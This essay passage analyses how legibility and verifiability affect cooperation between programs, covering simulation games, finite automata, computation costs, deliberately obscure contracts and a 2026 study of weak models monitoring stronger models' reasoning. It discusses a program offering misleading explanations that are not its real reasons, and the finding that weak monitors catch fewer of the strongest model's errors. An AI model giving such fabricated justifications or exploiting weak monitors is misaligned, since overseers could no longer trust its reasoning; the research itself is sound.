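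The following figures are invented. A simple program that 90% of partners can verify earns 2.8 points per meeting. A sophisticated program that only 40% can verify earns 1.8, plus whatever its skill adds. That skill must add more than 1 point per meeting to outweigh the lost cooperation.

The sophisticated program can also attach a certificate, which is a proof that it will cooperate. If 85% of partners accept the proof, the program earns 2.7 points per meeting before counting its skill. If producing the proof takes away 0.1 points per meeting, the skill only has to add more than 0.2 points for the program to come out ahead. The certificate is worth having as long as it reduces the program's score by less than 0.9 points, including any skill the program loses by becoming easier to prove things about.

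This example treats the 90% and 40% as fixed and assumes that no reader exploits the program. In practice, partners decide whether checking is worth the effort, and some are rivals who might exploit what they read.

### Paying to check

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. If Alice can't check what the system will do, she walks away and neither gains anything. Bobble therefore shows her some of the code, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system.

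This doesn't make Bobble completely reliable. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee, and if she never checked, Bobble would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both randomise:

- Checking saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected. At a fee of $7,000, she is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly if Bobble defects 7% of the time.
- Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting unchecked. It is indifferent if Alice trusts it blindly one time in six.

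Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. (There is still an equilibrium in which Bobble defects and Alice walks away.)

If the verification fee is *c* thousand dollars, Bobble defects *c*% of the time and Alice averages 25 − 1.25*c* thousand dollars. This is better for her than walking away as long as the fee is below $20,000. Bobble gets $25,000 at any fee up to that point and nothing above it. It therefore has good reason to bring the fee below $20,000 but no reason to reduce it further, although Alice would benefit if it did.

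Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

### How simplification can undo cooperation

A simple program is easier to read and often takes fewer resources to run. But players who try to simplify their programs may remove the part that protects cooperation. In Rubinstein's (1986) *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, players choose finite state machines to play an endless series of rounds. They care first about their average points per round and, if two machines score the same, prefer the one with fewer states. In each round, both players get 2 points if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3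 points and the other player loses 1.

Tit for tat needs one state for cooperating and another for defecting. When two tit for tat machines meet, neither enters its defecting state. Either player can delete that state and still average 2 points, so tit for tat against itself is not an equilibrium. The remaining one-state machine always cooperates, so the other player can earn 3 points a round by always defecting. Permanent retaliation has the same weakness. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

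Rubinstein also required that neither player would want to change machines later in the game. Two kinds of outcome meet this requirement. Either both players always defect, using one state each, or they take turns exploiting each other. The simplest machine for taking turns defects until its opponent cooperates, then cooperates once and starts again. If the opponent doesn't cooperate when its turn comes, the machine punishes it by staying in the defecting state, which it needs anyway. Two such machines, starting at opposite points in the cycle, average (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point each, half of what steady cooperation would give them.

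In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analysed players who choose their machines once, at the start. Penalising complexity still rules out many equilibria, but lasting cooperation is possible if the players begin by carrying out their threats. Binmore describes a machine that does this, called tat-for-tit, which defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects again. Two copies defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so neither has an unused state.

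A one-state machine does worse against tat-for-tit. If it always cooperates, it loses 1 point every round. If it always defects, it alternates between 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5. This result depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's numbers, the permanent defector would average (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation, and would use one fewer state, so tat-for-tit against itself would no longer be an equilibrium.

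### Does evolution favour the cooperative machines?

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, a working paper that they published as an article in 1992, argued that evolution can lead away from permanent defection. Under their modified definition of evolutionary stability, a population of tat-for-tit machines can last, and only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable. They compare a newcomer's average points across the whole population with everyone else's, and count states only if the points are equal. With Rubinstein's payoffs, this has the following effects:

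- A few tit for tat machines can invade a population of permanent defectors. They average 0 against defectors, because the single loss in the first round disappears in an endless average, and 2 against one another.
- Unconditional cooperators can invade tit for tat, because they earn 2 points in every match with one state fewer. Defectors can then exploit them.
- Unconditional cooperators can't invade tat-for-tit, because it keeps defecting against them. Its hostile opening protects the population from the simplification that undermines tit for tat.

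*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) replies that the result depends on the modified definition. Under the standard definition, permanent defection is the only stable strategy. Tit for tat can't invade it because it earns the same average against defectors and has an extra state. Cooperative machines are vulnerable to variants that have the same number of states but ignore their opponent's moves. Such a variant plays like the original when the two meet, so selection doesn't remove it, but permanent defectors can exploit it.

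The two sides disagree about whether a tiny saving in every match outweighs a large gain in a few. If tit for tat players make up a share *s* of a population of defectors, they gain about 2*s* points a round from meeting one another. If the extra state their strategy needs lowers their score by *k* points a round, they spread when 2*s* is more than *k*, so a very small group fails and a slightly larger one succeeds.

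Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, questions whether players would simplify so carelessly. Chen's players simplify only if neither player could then gain points by changing machines. Two players using permanent retaliation keep their unused states, since deleting the threat would invite defection. Players using tit for tat keep theirs for the same reason. A penalty for using memory doesn't by itself rule out cooperation either. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved that the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns if the penalty is subtracted from players' payoffs and they can choose their machines at random.

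A defecting state can also be worth keeping if some opponents defect. Against a permanent defector, tit for tat gets 1 point a round more with this state than it would by always cooperating. If a tenth of opponents are permanent defectors, the state is worth keeping as long as the penalty for its added complexity is below 0.1 points a round.

### When computation costs points

In a program game, the opponent can see that a player has simplified its program before choosing a move. If one of two CliqueBot players deletes the comparison that protects it, the other CliqueBot finds that the texts differ and defects. DupocBot does not deter simplification in this way. A player who faces DupocBot can submit CooperateBot, skip the proof search and still get 3 points. Two DupocBots are therefore not in equilibrium if computation lowers a player's payoff at all. PrudentBot could prevent this simplification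 because it defects against CooperateBot.

Fortnow's model multiplies a player's payoff by δ for every step its program runs, so reading the other player's program lowers the payoff. He proved that if δ is close enough to 1, programs can still support almost any bargain that gives both players more than they could otherwise secure. Each program checks that the other is the agreed one and, if it isn't, simulates it and chooses the most damaging response. A player who switched to a faster program would save a little computing time but lose the bargain.

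Each player's share of the gains has to outweigh what the player loses by spending time on reading. In one of Fortnow's examples, a player can get 1 point by choosing a certain action immediately, whatever the other player does. A bargain that gives this player just 1 point can't last, because the player would skip the computation. A player with a smaller share can also spend fewer steps on verification. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ at 1 − 10⁻¹², a player who gets 3 points from a bargain can spend about 1.1 trillion steps on it before defecting at once becomes just as good, while a player who gets 1.5 points can spend about 400 billion.

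Computing time also limits how sophisticated a program should be, even when nobody else needs to understand it. Fortnow considers a chess game worth 100 points for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. With the same δ, a program that runs for more than about 4.6 trillion steps gets less from winning than from resigning immediately. Searching the complete game takes far longer, so perfect play is not an equilibrium. A program does better if it searches only a few moves ahead and estimates who is winning.

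### Hiding a move without hiding the rule

Axelrod contrasted the prisoner's dilemma with chess, where a player gains by keeping its plans hidden. Kovařík and colleagues use a simpler game in which a hider and a guesser each pick a number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the guesser takes 1 point from the hider. Otherwise, the hider takes 1 point from the guesser.

The hider should use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. With ten numbers, it should pick each one a tenth of the time. The guesser then wins one game in ten and loses 0.8 points on average, whatever it guesses. If the hider picked 7 more often than the others, the guesser could do better by always guessing 7. But if the guesser can simulate the hider and learn the actual number, it wins every time. Simulation gains the guesser up to 1.8 points per game, and the hider loses the same amount. Kovařík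 and colleagues proved that adding simulation to any zero-sum game never leaves the simulator with less than the game's usual value, or the simulated player with more.

The hider can still publish its rule if its program picks the number with a private random device. A reader learns that each number has a one-in-ten chance, which doesn't help it guess. Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation also reveals the result of any random choice. That is reasonable for a program that calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value in its code, but not for one that uses a physical source the reader can't observe.

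Private randomness protects an agent in contests, but it is also a hidden input, which partners may refuse to accept. An agent that both competes and cooperates could avoid this conflict by having a short, checkable part of its program decide whether to cooperate and by using randomness only in contests.

When players see only each other's moves, even a small machine can be hard to predict. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied repeated zero-sum games in which both players' machines grow without limit. The larger machine gains no lasting advantage even if its size is a polynomial function of the smaller one's, such as its square. Publishing the code can remove this protection, because an opponent with the complete description of a deterministic machine can calculate each of its moves in advance.

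### Secrets, commitments and threats

Too much transparency can also prevent a deal that both sides want. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people can start a business worth 100 points to each. The second partner protects the profits with one of 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. If the first partner guesses it, they get 200 points and the second loses 10. If the first partner guesses wrong, they go to jail and lose 999.

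Without simulation, the first partner has no reason to guess the password, and the business goes ahead. If simulating the second partner costs little, the first will learn the password and take the money. The second partner expects this and refuses to join, so both lose 100 points. The business is safe only if simulation costs the first partner more than the 100 points they would gain from the theft. A certificate could avoid the problem by proving, without revealing the password, that the second partner will share the profits.

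Being readable can also let a player commit itself. The next table shows a game in which the row player can simulate the column player. The row player's points come first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column chooses Left, which is better for it whatever Row does. Row replies with Down and gets 2 points to Column's 1. If Row simulates Column, Column can choose Right, because Row will see this and choose Up. Column then gets 2 points and Row gets 1. Free simulation makes the second outcome possible, and if somebody pays Row to simulate, the first outcome is no longer possible.

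The same thing happens in games of threat, such as Chicken. When someone pays one player to simulate the other, only the equilibrium that favours the simulated player remains. Simulation can therefore make a readable player's threat effective, because the simulator foresees the threatened action and gives way.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns. This excludes threats that would leave the simulator worse off if it carried them out, so their work doesn't show that simulation lets the simulator make threats. Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case is a closer example of this danger, because a blackmailer who can read an agent's code can see that its policy is to pay.

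Kovařík and colleagues proved that, for games in general, it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation helps, in the sense of adding an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every existing one. In one of their examples, both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. The simulated player gets too little and opts out if simulation is free, and the simulator opts out if it is too expensive.

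### Contracts that are hard to read on purpose

The password protects both partners, but obscurity can also help one side and harm the other. In *A Model of Complex Contracts*, Jakobsen (2018) studies a principal (say, a company) who writes a contract and an agent (say, a customer) who has to work out what it means. The customer tells the company what type of customer they are, and the contract assigns an outcome to each answer.

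Each clause in the contract is clear, and together the clauses leave no ambiguity. But the customer can combine only *K* clauses at a time, and between steps remembers only which outcomes each answer could still lead to. Jakobsen compares this to Sudoku, where a puzzle is hard if the player must combine many rules at once to fill in another square. A customer who gets stuck judges each answer by its worst remaining outcome.

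One of Jakobsen's examples has three types of customer and five outcomes. Type 1 likes outcome 5 best, then 4, and so on down to 1. Suppose the company wants to give type 1 outcome 3 and type 2 outcome 4. If it said so plainly, type 1 customers would claim to be type 2. The company can prevent this as follows:

1. It writes 23 clauses. Each tells the customer that the contract is one of 24 possibilities and excludes one of them.
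2. After reading any single clause, a type 1 customer knows that answering truthfully leads to outcome 3, 4 or 5, and claiming to be type 2 leads to 3 or 4.
3. The worst case is outcome 3 for both answers, so the customer has no reason to lie.
4. To rule out even one more outcome, the customer would have to combine six clauses at once.

The contract works on everyone who can combine at most five clauses, so the company doesn't need to know how able its customers are. A customer who can combine six will work out the whole contract. The company can raise this threshold by adding possible answers, which makes the contract longer.

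In Jakobsen's model, customers accept an obscure contract because even its worst case is at least as good as refusing it. But in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with an unreadable opponent risks the worst payoff in the game. Programs like DupocBot therefore don't cooperate with an obscure program.

Complex contracts can also serve both sides. Jakobsen considers a company that wants each employee to choose the most suitable medical insurance, but can't describe the plans in simple terms. It can try to write them so that employees make the right choice even if they understand only some of the clauses.

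### Does skill have to be hard to explain?

An agent may be hard to understand because it is good at what it does. *Limits to Legibility* gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and a person can follow that search as a series of board positions. It also uses a neural network, trained on an enormous number of games, to judge how promising a position is, and nobody can easily explain those judgements. If the programmers moved computing power from the network to the search, AlphaGo's play would be easier to follow but weaker. A Go grandmaster who always had to play the move with the best explicit justification would also play worse.

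Demanding reasons can also produce misleading ones. AlphaGo could pick out a few lines of play that happen to support the network's judgement and present them as an explanation. A reader might find them convincing, but they would not be why the program chose the move, and refuting them would not change its choice. The essay suggests giving the track record of such judgements instead, for example how often similar ones proved correct. It argues from analogy and personal experience, not measurements.

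The loss of skill also depends on what readers want to verify. Having to explain every move could make a strong player much weaker, but proving that it will follow the rules need not affect how it chooses among legal moves. The delivery companies' wrapper, for example, enforces the loan of trucks without changing the route planner.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well weaker language models can follow stronger ones. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models on problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission tests. They gave two small models progressively longer opening sections of each trace and checked whether these models could solve the problem from there. A trace scored well if it helped throughout,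 not only at the end where the answer appears.

They then asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. The last column of the table shows how well this worked in mathematics when the mistakes were the stronger model's own. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a monitor catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms.

| Model | Correct answers | Rank for helping weaker models | Weak monitors' score |
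|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 81% | 11th of 12 | 0.470 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 76% | 9th | 0.630 |
| **Kimi-K2-Thinking** | 70% | 1st | 0.804 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 70% | 3rd | 0.846 |

The most accurate model was nearly the hardest to follow, and weak monitors were worse at judging its mistakes than those of the other three models. But the general link between accuracy and being hard to follow is modest. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness to weaker models. The correlation calculated from the twelve models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The models ranked third and fourth for accuracy were among the three easiest to follow.

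Length was a better guide to how much a trace helped weaker models. Longer traces tended to help more, probably because they left out fewer steps. Average length ranged from 686 tokens, or pieces of text, to 5,716. Writing more takes more computing time, so part of the tradeoff for legibility is in computing time instead of accuracy. Helpfulness predicted monitoring best in mathematics, where a small model can check each step. In science, the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the facts they needed.

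Developers may be able to reduce this trade-off. Roytburg and colleagues found that several reward models, the systems that score answers during training, barely rewarded helping weaker models. The study left out the leading commercial models, whose developers show only summaries of the models' reasoning, and it didn't test whether training for legibility would reduce accuracy.

### When each side wins

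The calculation in the opening illustration changes in a contest. Suppose a rival that can read the agent's code can predict its moves and take points from it, while a rival that can't read it breaks even. As before, 90% of others can read the simple program and 40% can read the sophisticated one. The table shows how many extra points per meeting the sophisticated program must earn through skill to match the simple one.

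| Share of meetings that are contests | Being predicted costs 1 point | Being predicted costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **20%** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **40%** | 0.4 | 0, since it is already ahead |

The simple program does better when most meetings offer a gain from cooperation, partners have the resources to check its code, and they cooperate only with programs that pass. The last condition failed in the 2013 LessWrong tournament, where too few opponents rewarded programs that were easy to verify. The simple program also needs a policy that is safe to reveal. If it cooperates with everyone or gives in to blackmail, agents that read its code will exploit it.

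A sophisticated program does better than an easily read one when it gains more from its skill than it loses in cooperation, or when contests are common and private randomness isn't available. It also does better when others have to deal with it whether or not they understand it, as a customer might with the only insurer in town.

A sophisticated program with a narrow certificate can do better than either a simple program or a sophisticated one without a certificate. Suppose 40% of meetings are contests and a program loses 4 points when a rival predicts its moves. The simple program then averages 0.24 points per meeting and the sophisticated one 0.44, before counting skill. If the sophisticated program gives up 0.1 points for a certificate that convinces 85% of partners and reveals nothing to rivals about its moves in contests, it averages 0.88.
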